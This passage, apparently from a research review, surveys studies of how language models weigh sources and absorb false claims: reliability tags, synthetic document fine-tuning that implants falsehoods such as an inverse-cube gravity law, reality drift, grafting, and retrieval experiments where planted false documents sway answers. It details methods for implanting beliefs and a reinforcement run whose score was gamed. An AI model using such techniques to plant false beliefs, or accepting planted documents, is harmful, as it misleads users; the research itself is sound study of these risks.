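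The experiment supports the condition in the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that models favour truth. Joshi and colleagues chose at random which meaning of each operator to call true. A model could learn only that the speakers formed two groups, each consistent across operators, and "truthful" was the researchers' name for one of them. This agrees with Krestnikov's finding that correct answers had no advantage over a single coherent false rule. To learn which group is right, a model needs something else in its training that favours that group, such as fine-tuning on truthful answers.

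The small models also kept both the true and the false answer available. Just before the models answered, probes could read the true result of the unseen operator 92 to 100% of the time and the false result 79 to 96%, whichever kind of speaker the equation named. Probes for the result of an unrelated operation were right less than half of the time. The models apparently computed both answers and then selected one to suit the speaker, much as the models that Pham and colleagues trained kept the rival biography in their weights. Real text is harder because it seldom labels its speakers so clearly and truthful people disagree about many things.

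### Tags that mark text as reliable

A model that knows how a source talks could still absorb everything the source says. Human readers absorb less from a source that has misled them before. *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether training leads models to do the same.

They took 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each, and replaced every name with a random string. A typical question asked when "xyz" was born. Separate training examples, called definitions, linked a string to a person, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". Here "qwerty" is a tag, itself a meaningless string. The experiment used two tags and ran in two stages:

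1. The model trained on questions with answers and on definitions. Definitions with one tag always named the right person, while definitions with the other always named the wrong one. No example contained both a definition and a question, so the model could learn a tag's reliability only by connecting separate examples.
2. The same model trained on definitions of new strings, with no questions about them. Half had the reliable tag and half the unreliable one, but now both kinds were accurate.

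After the first stage, the model answered new questions about a string better if it had seen a reliable definition of the string than if it had seen no definition. It did slightly worse with an unreliable definition than with none, so it had absorbed some of the false definitions even though questions in its training data contradicted them.

The second-stage data did not favour either tag, but the model still answered more questions correctly about strings defined with the reliable one. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it made more use of those with the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues later named this effect implicit meta-learning, because the model learns how to learn from each kind of text without being trained to do so.

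The effect was statistically clear but small on ordinary questions about a person's life. It was substantially larger for direct questions about who "xyz" was.

How well the tag predicted accuracy also mattered. When the tag was right half the time in the first stage, the model ignored it. As the tag became more reliable, the model distinguished more strongly between definitions with different tags. When the tag was right 95% of the time, the model relied on it more than on accuracy. It absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training questions showed which definitions were true. Relying on the tag can therefore help a model tell true claims from false ones on average, but it can also lead the model to accept a trusted source's mistakes.

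Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect in several families of language model and in an image classifier. It was weak in a small model trained from scratch. In T5, an older type of model, it appeared clearly on one dataset but not on another. It also depended on word order, since on direct questions about who a string stood for, it appeared only when the definition ended with the person's name. All these tests used artificial data.

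#### Possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that the model learned to read the tags as "is" and "isn't". Krasheninnikov argues in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* that this would explain how the model interprets a tag in its context, but not why training on tagged text changes its later answers by different amounts depending on the tag.

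Alternatively, the model might store all definitions but retrieve only the reliable ones. If it checked the tag when answering, its internal activity should show which tag a string's definition had. Probes could not find this information in the standard setup, although the effect was present. The model might instead store reliable and unreliable definitions in different places and search only one of them.

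The explanation with the most direct evidence concerns gradients, the changes in the weights that training examples would produce. After the first stage, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were closer in direction to those of the matching questions, so learning such a definition would also move the model towards the right answers. The effect weakened when each training step averaged over more examples, as expected under this explanation, but the model's general performance also fell, so the cause remains unsettled.

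#### Later tests

*Taken out of context* (2023) tested whether GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) could learn which of two named sources to rely on. The training text gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots, one from "TechNews" and one from "BusinessNews" for each chatbot. For 40 of the chatbots, further text with no named source supported one of the two descriptions. The model then had to predict what the remaining 20 did.

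| Share of the supporting text that agreed with TechNews | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

These effects are much larger than those of the tags, partly because the model had to choose between two rival descriptions of the same chatbot. Frequency matching would also be expected to produce the 92% in a model that always gives its likelier answer. The experiment doesn't establish belief in the behavioural sense, because the test only required the model to recall a description. When the researchers tried to get models to act on the more reliable source's description, the early results were inconclusive.

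Models can also encode when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a model with about one billion parameters on six sets of facts about different people, one set after another. A probe could then distinguish people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, including people the probe had not been trained on. With extra fine-tuning, the model itself could name the right stage about 80% of the time. After long further training on all six sets mixed together, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal also grew with the amount of training on a set, so it does not depend only on when the set was learned. A model could use this signal to prefer newer claims to outdated ones, but the study did not show that it did.

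A model may not use what it has learned about sources when it answers. According to *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), bigger and newer models were no better than others at adjusting their answers to a source's reliability.

### Source labels in pretraining

Some developers label training documents with their source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), each document began with its web domain, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org", for the first 90% of training. Models trained only on labelled text did worse without the label, evidently because some of what they had learned was tied to it, so the last 10% of training used plain documents.

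*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) compared several kinds of label. A model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the test results of a standard model trained on 100 billion. Scores for a document's educational quality and labels for its topic made no noticeable difference. A quality score is closer than an address to a rating of trustworthiness, so the benefit probably came from knowing the source rather than from a judgement about it. Neither experiment measured whether the models became better at telling true claims from false ones.

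Labels can also have drawbacks. In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels weakened a model's ability to infer a text's hidden type from a short passage. A model that has always been given the source gets less practice at working it out, and most prompts don't come with a source label.

### Belief that depends on a tag

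Sutradhar and Roger's *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* is the most direct test of context-dependent belief. They started from synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on many machine-written documents that treat a chosen claim as true. This method normally requires a separate training run for each set of claims. They wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a special tag in its prompt.

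Sutradhar and Roger had a language model write about 10,000 false facts on 31 subjects, then had other models write news articles, textbook passages and similar documents that treated those facts as true. They put a tag stating the relevant fact before each document and trained a model to predict the document but not the tag. They also mixed in documents about true facts, along with ordinary requests in which the tag was missing, empty or irrelevant. The original model wrote the answers to these requests, which showed the new model how to respond when the tag gave no useful information.

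The test put a false fact the model had never seen into the tag and asked questions that depended on it. For example, if the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, a question might ask how old the company is. On simple questions, the rate of belief in unseen facts was 0.09 for the original 8-billion-parameter model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Some of these answers mentioned the prompt as their source, which suggests the model was following an instruction more than believing a claim. Excluding those answers, the rate was about 0.54 at 100 facts and 0.76 at 4,000. By both measures, the first 100 facts produced most of the gain, and each tenfold increase after that added roughly 0.1.

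The unseen facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate without mentions of the prompt rose from about 16% at 100 facts to about 60% at 4,000. A larger model (27 billion parameters) acted on about 90% of the tagged facts, but did so without mentioning the prompt at most 20% of the time. It may have been complying with the tag rather than believing the tagged facts.

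The smaller model learned to be credulous inside the tag, accepting whatever it contained, so it was poor at telling true claims from false ones there. This does not establish whether the model also became more credulous outside the tag.

#### When the separation fails

Whether the models believed the false facts only when the tag was present depended on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Sutradhar and Roger compared three rates. With the tag, all three produced the same level of belief after 64 steps. Without it, belief stayed at the original model's level at the lowest rate but rose at both higher ones, a difference that testing only with the tag would have missed.

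The mix of training examples mattered at least as much. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on the documents alone, without the ordinary requests, belief without the tag reached 0.56 even at the lowest rate, and 0.67 and 0.77 at the higher ones. Every document contained both the tag and the false claim, so the documents could teach a model that the claim follows the tag. Only the ordinary requests showed that the claim should not appear elsewhere.

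A model whose answers looked well separated also showed signs of leakage internally. Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" surfaced in a model's internal activity after it had read a false statement. For statements inside the tag, the count fell from 1.46 in the original model to almost zero after training. For the same kind of statement in the prompt without a tag, it fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Training had therefore weakened the internal sign of falsehood even where there was no tag, though less than where there was one. A lower count doesn't necessarily mean a higher rate of belief, so this is weaker evidence of leakage than the answers in the other runs.

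Training a model on a single fact damaged its ability to tell real things from invented ones more than training with the tag did, but it also produced firmer beliefs. When a user twice insisted that a tagged claim was wrong, the original model still asserted the claim in 0.6% of conversations and the tag-trained model in 47%. Models trained on one fact each did so more often than either.

#### Training against the measure

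Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. They rewarded answers that acted on the tagged fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in the model's written reasoning. This raised the rate of belief, on some tests to the level of models trained on a single fact.

However, the reward was almost the same as the measure of belief, so a higher score became weaker evidence that the model believed the fact. A model could score higher by coming to treat the fact as true, or just by no longer mentioning where it came from. The score was misleading in one failed run, where the model's written reasoning shrank to almost nothing but its measured rate of belief was a perfect 1.0.

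The reward didn't use the Jacobian lens, so the lens can serve as a partial check. After reinforcement learning, the more often the lens showed words for falsehood while the model answered questions about a tagged fact, the less likely the model was to stand by that fact when challenged (a correlation of −0.37). There was no such relation before this training. The lens seems to pick up some real differences in how firmly the model holds its claims, but it can't show how much of the higher score was due to belief.

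### Where a context ends

In these experiments a tag marked the context exactly. Ordinary prompts have no such boundary, and a model may treat a new prompt as similar to one from its training. This can happen with inoculation prompting, a method for confining unwanted traits. Developers add an instruction that asks for the trait during training and leave it out in use. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that the model may then learn to show the trait only when a trigger is present. Because the instruction already accounts for the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere.

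The confined trait can return without the original instruction. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), it came back more strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to its state during training. This similarity predicted its return better than similarity in wording or meaning did. The experiments covered two behaviours in one family of models and showed only a correlation. If beliefs work the same way, a false claim learned in one setting could surface in another that looks different to a human reader, and testing without the original tag would not be enough to rule that out.

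## What training on false claims does to a model's other beliefs

A model can come to believe from its training data that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F without becoming credulous about other subjects. To find out whether a false belief affects a model's other beliefs, researchers train it to believe a false claim in every context, then test what else it believes.

### Implanting a false claim

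Synthetic document fine-tuning is a common way to do this. Slocum and colleagues carried it out in four steps:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It gave background, supporting reasons and consequences, which settle questions that a single sentence leaves open. If gravity followed a different law, for instance, would a year still be the same length?
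2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then proposed specific documents of each kind, wrote them and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per claim.
3. They put the same short tag in front of every document and added 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished chatbot, to predict the documents and web pages but not the tag.

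The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the claim everywhere, as models often did without them. One model had learned that a drug called Relyvrio did well in trials, and when a user asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, it worked the drug into the plot. Such models also named the implanted claim at similar rates whether the user asked what true information or what false information they had recently learned. The claim's prominence in their answers does not by itself show that they had become worse at judging truth.

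### How deep the belief goes

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in this way, usually one per model. The claims fell into four classes, according to how strongly they conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Class | Example | Conflict with existing knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
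| Events before it ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Contradicts news reports |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

They compared the method with two that need less computation. The first stated the claim in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions. The second, mechanistic editing, overwrote the part of the network where a fact appears to be stored.

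**Generality.** A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when it writes code for a smart oven, and account for it when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Models trained on the documents passed such tests for most claims, as did models that had the claim in their prompt. Models changed by mechanistic editing mostly failed. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model on paraphrases of the original description instead of varied documents, it answered direct questions just as well but applied the claim much less often.

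Later users of the method had more trouble. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) report that models at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, recalled an implanted fact when asked about it but ignored it when reasoning and acting during a task. The researchers got better results when they removed the tag and the web pages and wrote documents that resembled the task. Counting correct answers to direct questions therefore overestimates how often the method produces belief in the behavioural sense.

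**Robustness.** Models trained on a false claim also usually kept asserting it when Slocum and colleagues told them that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles. Models given the claim in their prompt instead often dropped it. Even trained models easily gave up egregious claims. For example, the model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it an error when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it.

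Slocum and colleagues found that reasoning for longer had almost no effect on whether a model believed false claims implanted by training. They implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions and question its own knowledge. They varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which it only repeated itself. In one case the model recalled that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on the implanted figure of 450°F. It changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, usually towards the truth on egregious claims but towards the falsehood on plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training for reasoning doesn't reward models for questioning firmly held beliefs, and that later training could change this.

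A truth probe trained on a model's internal representations of general knowledge classified most false claims implanted by training as true, and the facts they replaced as false. But it did the same for claims that were only in the prompt, which models readily gave up, so its results are weak evidence of how firmly a model holds a claim.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in a smaller model. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones on all subjects but one, then tested them on the one left out. The probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Even the successes may not show that the model disbelieved the statements, because the probes seem to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked. The synthetic documents contained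 more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

#### Plausibility as a defence

The best predictor of whether training succeeded was the probability that the original model assigned to the false claim. Slocum and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, it accounted for roughly 60% of the variation in most measures of belief (r² near 0.6). The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

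Existing knowledge therefore gives a model some protection, and it best resists claims that conflict with most of what it knows. But the protection is limited, since models typically came to believe a false claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents further strengthened belief in egregious claims. Larger models were no more resistant, and on some tests they believed the false claims more strongly. The high scores for events after the training data ended are also less impressive than they look, because Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events and implanted the claim that they never happened, which the original model often found more plausible anyway.

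### Unreliable documents

Slocum and colleagues revised their training documents to test whether a model discounts claims from dubious sources, as a careful reader would. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to invented ones, and a third removed every name and affiliation. All three produced about the same level of belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language lowered belief somewhat on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Making the documents consistent and direct about the claim mattered much more than making them realistic.

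This seems to conflict with the finding of Li and colleagues that models favour claims written in a formal style. The results may differ because their model had to choose between two versions of each fact, supported by equal numbers of texts. In synthetic document fine-tuning, every document that mentions the claim supports it, so the model has no conflicting versions to choose between, whatever kind of source it prefers.

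Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of each training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version identified exactly which parts were untrue. These notices reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Yet when the models were given such a document in their prompt and asked whether to trust it, they easily noticed the warning and identified the document as false.

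A model can assess a document it reads in its context, but training on that document rewards the model for predicting the text, whether or not it is true. No training example showed the model that it should reject the claim when there was no warning. Slocum and colleagues did prevent belief by training a model on conversations in which an instruction labelled the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. When later asked without that instruction, the model answered truthfully. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model role-plays without changing its ordinary answers.

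Training on a document can make a model accept a claim that it would have rejected if it had read the same document in a prompt. This doesn't mean the trained model will be more credulous about the next claim it reads.

### Related and unrelated statements

A blog post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, describes a direct test of whether the damage spreads. It used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and three egregious claims: wrong instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and mathematics whose results depend on where one is. The measuring instrument was a truth probe of a simple kind. If *a* is the model's internal activity after it reads a statement, the probe's estimate that the statement is true is

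p = σ(w · a), with w = (mean *a* for true statements) − (mean *a* for false statements)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe was then applied to 40 simple statements unrelated to the training, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. For comparison, the 8-billion-parameter model also trained on three sets of text with no implanted falsehoods.

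| Training | 3B: true | 3B: false | 8B: true | 8B: false | 8B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Cakes (40,000 documents) | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Dwarf planet (60,000) | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics depends on place (80,000) | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Travel bookings | – | – | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Helpful conversations | – | – | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
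| Correct mathematics problems | – | – | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Training on each of the three false claims narrowed the gap between true and false statements, and retraining the probe on the altered models did not restore it. Training on neutral and truthful conversations left the gap unchanged. But correct mathematics narrowed it more than the false cake recipes did, so falsehood can't be the only cause. A sudden change of subject matter or format may be enough. The number of documents could also matter. The gap in the larger model shrank as that number rose, although each set of documents also concerned a different claim.

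Both models became worse at distinguishing true statements from false ones, but in different ways. In the smaller model, false statements scored as more true than before, which is consistent with growing credulity. In the larger model, false statements scored about as low as before but true statements scored lower, which looks more like doubt. With only 40 statements, small differences in these scores mean little.

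The post also tracked statements that would become more likely if the implanted claim were true. For the dwarf planet, one was that schools had updated their science curricula. The smaller model's estimates for such statements rose by 0.27 for cakes, 0.05 for the planet and 0.10 for mathematics, but its estimates for some unrelated statements changed as well. The larger model's estimates for unrelated statements changed little, but it failed to infer the consequences of two of the three claims. Its estimate for the cake claim itself rose by 0.38, while its estimate for related statements fell by 0.02. Belief revision includes revising what follows from a claim, so by this measure the larger model's revision was often incomplete. Llama 3.3 70B, in contrast, used implanted claims in indirect estimates. The two studies' different model sizes or different measures could explain the discrepancy.

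### Telling real things from invented ones

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found a larger change. They asked models questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. Their list had 50 real people, places, companies, objects and AI systems, 49 from well-known fiction, and 47 that they made up and could not find on the web. Separation is the average probability of "real" for the real entities minus the average for the others:

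separation = mean P(real | real entities) − mean P(real | invented entities)

A model's reality drift is the amount of separation between real and made-up entities that it loses in training. Nutter and colleagues used documents about an invented AI system, PRISM-4, and its invented maker, Nexus Research. They trained a separate model for each of four unusual habits that the documents attributed to the system, such as promoting itself. On average, the separation fell from 87.4 to 31.4 points in Qwen3-14B and from 78.0 to 22.6 points in Llama 3.3 70B. None of the made-up entities on the list was related to the documents.

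In many cases, "real" and "fictional" together received less than 5% of the model's probability, so comparing only these two words could mislead. Nutter and colleagues therefore also had the models write replies and used another model to judge whether each reply treated the entity as real. The table gives both measures for Qwen3-14B, on a slightly smaller list.

| | Real | Famous fiction | Made-up |
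|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities, before training | 91.3% | 6.5% | 5.7% |
| Word probabilities, after | 91.5% | 52.8% | 60.1% |
| Written replies, before training | 99.7% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Written replies, after | 98.5% | 30.3% | 58.2% |

The word probabilities overstated how much the model had come to treat famous fiction as real. But by both measures, the trained model treated well over half of the made-up entities as real.

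PRISM-4 is an invented entity, so training on documents about it might particularly encourage a model to assume that unfamiliar names are real. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger ran a similar test on 25 versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They paired 24 invented entities with real ones of the same kind, such as the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. They also tested the model whose training had confined thousands of false facts to a tag.

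| | P(real), real entities | P(real), invented entities | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on a single false fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained with the tag | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Confidence in real entities held in every case, and the whole loss came from invented ones. A general bias towards answering "real" could produce this pattern, because confidence in real entities was already close to the maximum and the bias would show up mostly among invented ones. The measure *d′* separates the ability to distinguish the two kinds from such a bias. Treating the average probabilities as acceptance rates, which is only a rough approximation, *d′* falls from about 4.0 to 2.2 after training on a single fact and to 2.9 after training with the tag. The models had therefore become worse at telling real entities from invented ones, as well as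 more inclined to answer "real".

Of this group of experiments, these results come closest to showing general credulity. The training made the models accept more false claims on unrelated subjects, without a matching increase for true ones. The effect occurred mainly where the models had no knowledge to draw on. For famous fiction, such as Hogwarts, separation in the single-fact models fell only from 0.992 to 0.925. Sutradhar and Roger also found no clear loss on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics. A model could therefore keep its factual knowledge and still become more likely to treat a name it had never seen as real. The test covers only whether something exists, so it doesn't show whether such a model would also be more easily persuaded by a false report about a real company.

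When Nutter and colleagues applied truth probes to Qwen3-14B, the gap between the scores for real and made-up entities fell from 30.0 to 9.7 points. This was mainly because the score for real entities dropped from 76% to 60%, while the score for made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. This resembles the larger model in the blog post, where true statements also scored lower. Both the probes and the model's answers show that it became worse at telling real from made-up entities, but the probes suggest it became more doubtful and the answers suggest it became more accepting. The answers are more direct evidence of whether the model behaves credulously.

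### Falsehood or fine-tuning

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a finished chatbot to predict plain documents again, which can damage more than its beliefs. Højmark and Scheurer found that 2 to 10% of gpt-oss-120b's replies trailed off into random text or something like a web page, although another model had almost no such failures. In reply to a reader, they also reported lower scores on tests of knowledge and instruction following. Nutter and colleagues found that models' preferences between pairs of options became less consistent. Some of the reality drift might be part of this general damage and have little to do with whether the documents were true.

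To test this, Nutter and colleagues used a method they call grafting. They trained the original pretrained model, which had not yet learned to be a chatbot, on the synthetic documents. They then added the resulting change in its weights to the finished chatbot:

W(grafted) = W(chatbot) + [W(pretrained + documents) − W(pretrained)]

The grafted model receives the same false information, but training on the documents never directly changes the weights that chat training produced. In Qwen3-14B, belief in five false facts reached about the same level in the grafted model (82%) as in one trained in the usual way (84%). The separation between real and made-up entities, originally 87.3 points, fell to 80.5 in the grafted model and 60.3 in the other. The average score on ability tests fell by less than one point with grafting and by more than twelve without it.

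Both models believed the same false facts about equally, so belief in those facts can't explain most of the difference in damage. When the documents enter training also matters a great deal. In another model, OLMo-3-32B, separation fell by 3 points when the documents were introduced before any chat training, and by 23 to 30 points when the same documents were introduced at later stages. Introducing them early also produced somewhat weaker intended behaviour in that model, which may account for part of the gap.

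Other details of the training also affect the damage. When Nutter and colleagues put a tag in front of every document, as Slocum and colleagues had done, the average probability that Qwen3-14B gave to made-up entities being real fell from 58.8% to 27.7%, but the intended behaviour also weakened. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 284 billion parameters, lost only 7 points of separation. However, it also believed less firmly in the invented AI system, and Nutter and colleagues had not adjusted the training for its size, so this doesn't establish that large models are safer.

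#### Narrow fine-tuning and broad pretraining

All these methods are narrow compared with pretraining. They give a model thousands of documents that agree about one subject, late in its training and with nothing to contradict them. Ordinary pretraining text covers millions of subjects and includes true claims that contradict most of the false ones. If these methods damage a model's judgement, that is therefore only weak evidence that pretraining does too.

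In an experiment closer to pretraining, Nutter and colleagues continued training the pretrained Qwen3-14B on equal amounts of synthetic documents and educational web text, then trained it as a chatbot on 200,000 examples. A control model had web text in place of the synthetic documents. The model trained on the synthetic documents gave the invented AI system and its maker a probability of about 95% of being real, compared with 53% for the control. Its estimates for unrelated made-up entities were only 5 points higher than the control's. When the control model was trained on the same documents after its chat training, it rated the unrelated entities 61% likely to be real, and its score on school mathematics fell from 82% to 3%.

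A model can thus learn a false story thoroughly before chat training and remain almost as good at recognising other made-up claims. The experiment used documents about only one habit, and far less chat training than commercial models receive. Its false documents also told a single consistent story.

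## How models weigh conflicting documents and sources

A false claim can also affect a model's answers without any training. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the web or a database and puts the documents it finds into the model's context. These documents may contradict the model's stored knowledge or each other. The model needs them to answer questions about events after its training, but if it accepts everything in them, it will also accept any false claims they contain.

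### Stored knowledge against a document

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) measured how often models make each kind of mistake. Six models answered 1,294 questions on six subjects, including drug doses, Olympic records and news, first without help and then with a document. Some documents contained the correct answer, while in others the researchers had replaced it with one that ranged from slightly wrong to absurd. The table covers cases where either the model's own answer or the document was right, but not both.

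| Model | Followed the document when only it was right | Followed the document when only the model was right | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% | 58.8 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% | 48.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 49.0% | 37.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% | 29.5 |
| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 52.9% | 26.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 21.5 |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted correct documents equally often, but GPT-4o gave up a correct answer for a wrong document about twice as often as Claude Opus did. The gap between a model's two rates measures how well it tells correct documents from wrong ones, although the rates come from different questions. Models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so part of the gap may reflect their confidence rather than anything in the documents.

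A model followed the document less often when it was more confident in its own answer. When the probability of that answer was 10 percentage points higher, the rate of following the document was 1 to 4.5 points lower, depending on the subject.

The document's plausibility also mattered. Without a document, GPT-4o gave 20 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation. It changed its answer when the document gave the correct figure, 30 mg, but also when the document gave a false figure of 45 mg. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o kept its own answer. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" as the name of the tennis player Sandy Gumulya, but not "Sandy Bubbleyumya". A model's stored knowledge therefore protects it better against large errors in a document than against small ones.

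Models followed documents partly because the standard prompt told them to. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-4 to use its own judgement as well, it followed documents less often, especially when it was confident in its own answer. A model can also follow a document without believing it. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, when an unmodified Qwen3-8B gave answers consistent with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source.

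In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked seven models whether claims from fact-checking websites were true. To separate confident answers from uncertain ones, they counted a verdict as confident if the model gave it every time. They then showed the models either accurate evidence or a falsified version of it.

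DeepSeek-V3 corrected 41% of its confident errors after seeing accurate evidence and abandoned 28% of its confident correct verdicts after seeing false evidence. When it was uncertain, it changed its answer more often (67% and 56%) but was no better at telling accurate evidence from false. Llama 3 8B corrected 31% of its confident errors and abandoned 70% of its confident correct verdicts. GPT-4o wrote the false evidence, which may have contradicted the truth more plainly than the genuine evidence supported it.

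### Sources that models should distrust

Wu and colleagues tested how models respond to a document's content. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, examined whether models also consider a document's source. They had GPT-4o write about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, ranging from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to fan fiction and unattributed conspiratorial rants. They labelled each document with its supposed web address. Because the subjects were invented, models could not answer from stored knowledge.

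The prompt told models to ignore untrustworthy sources. In the first task, the only relevant document was unreliable, and the model should have said it did not know the answer. In the second, a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one. In the third, the model wrote a summary using both kinds of document and should have left out anything found only in the unreliable one. The table shows how often models failed when the unreliable document was a rant and any reliable document imitated the *New York Times*.

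| Model | Only the rant | Rant contradicts newspaper | Summary of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 43.0% | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o | 99.3% | 16.8% | 33.3% |
| o4-mini | 99.7% | 5.7% | 31.3% |
| o3 | 100.0% | 4.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The reasoning models o3 and o4-mini chose the newspaper's answer about 95% of the time when it disagreed with the rant, so they could evidently tell the two sources apart. But they almost never declined to answer when the rant was their only source. They also often used its claims in summaries, where they didn't have to choose between sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, though it still repeated 71% of the claims it found only in fan fiction. In one summary task, it wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction was not a factual source, yet its summary included a grant programme that appeared only in the story.

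As in the earlier tests with false notices, a model's judgement of a source influenced its later behaviour too little. Real articles were harder to tell apart than synthetic documents. When Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters reports with articles from unreliable sites and inserted contradictory details, GPT-4o failed 29% of the time, compared with an average of 20% on synthetic pairs.

### Source preferences and repetition

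Most conflicts are between sources that are less obviously good or bad. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied 13 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used 7,440 pairs of tables, each pair describing the same invented person, building, event or other subject but differing in one fact. The model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers measured how much its probabilities changed when they attributed each table to an invented source:

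preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Here, A is the version in one of the tables. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first table would not look like a preference for its source.

All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers also had an advantage. Earlier experiments found a similar preference for formal writing, but here every table had the same format, so style cannot explain the ranking.

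Repetition could reverse these preferences. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency's table against a social media claim, which they strengthened in three ways.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 |

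All 13 models favoured the social media claim when its table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. When a single table named two users, the models still preferred the government.

A careful reader would do nearly the opposite. Suppose a report is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false. Starting from even odds, one report raises the odds to 3 to 1, and a second, independent report raises them to 9 to 1. A copy of the first report adds no evidence, so the odds stay at 3 to 1. The models gave a copy almost as much weight as a second user's table. People similarly tend to find repeated statements more believable.

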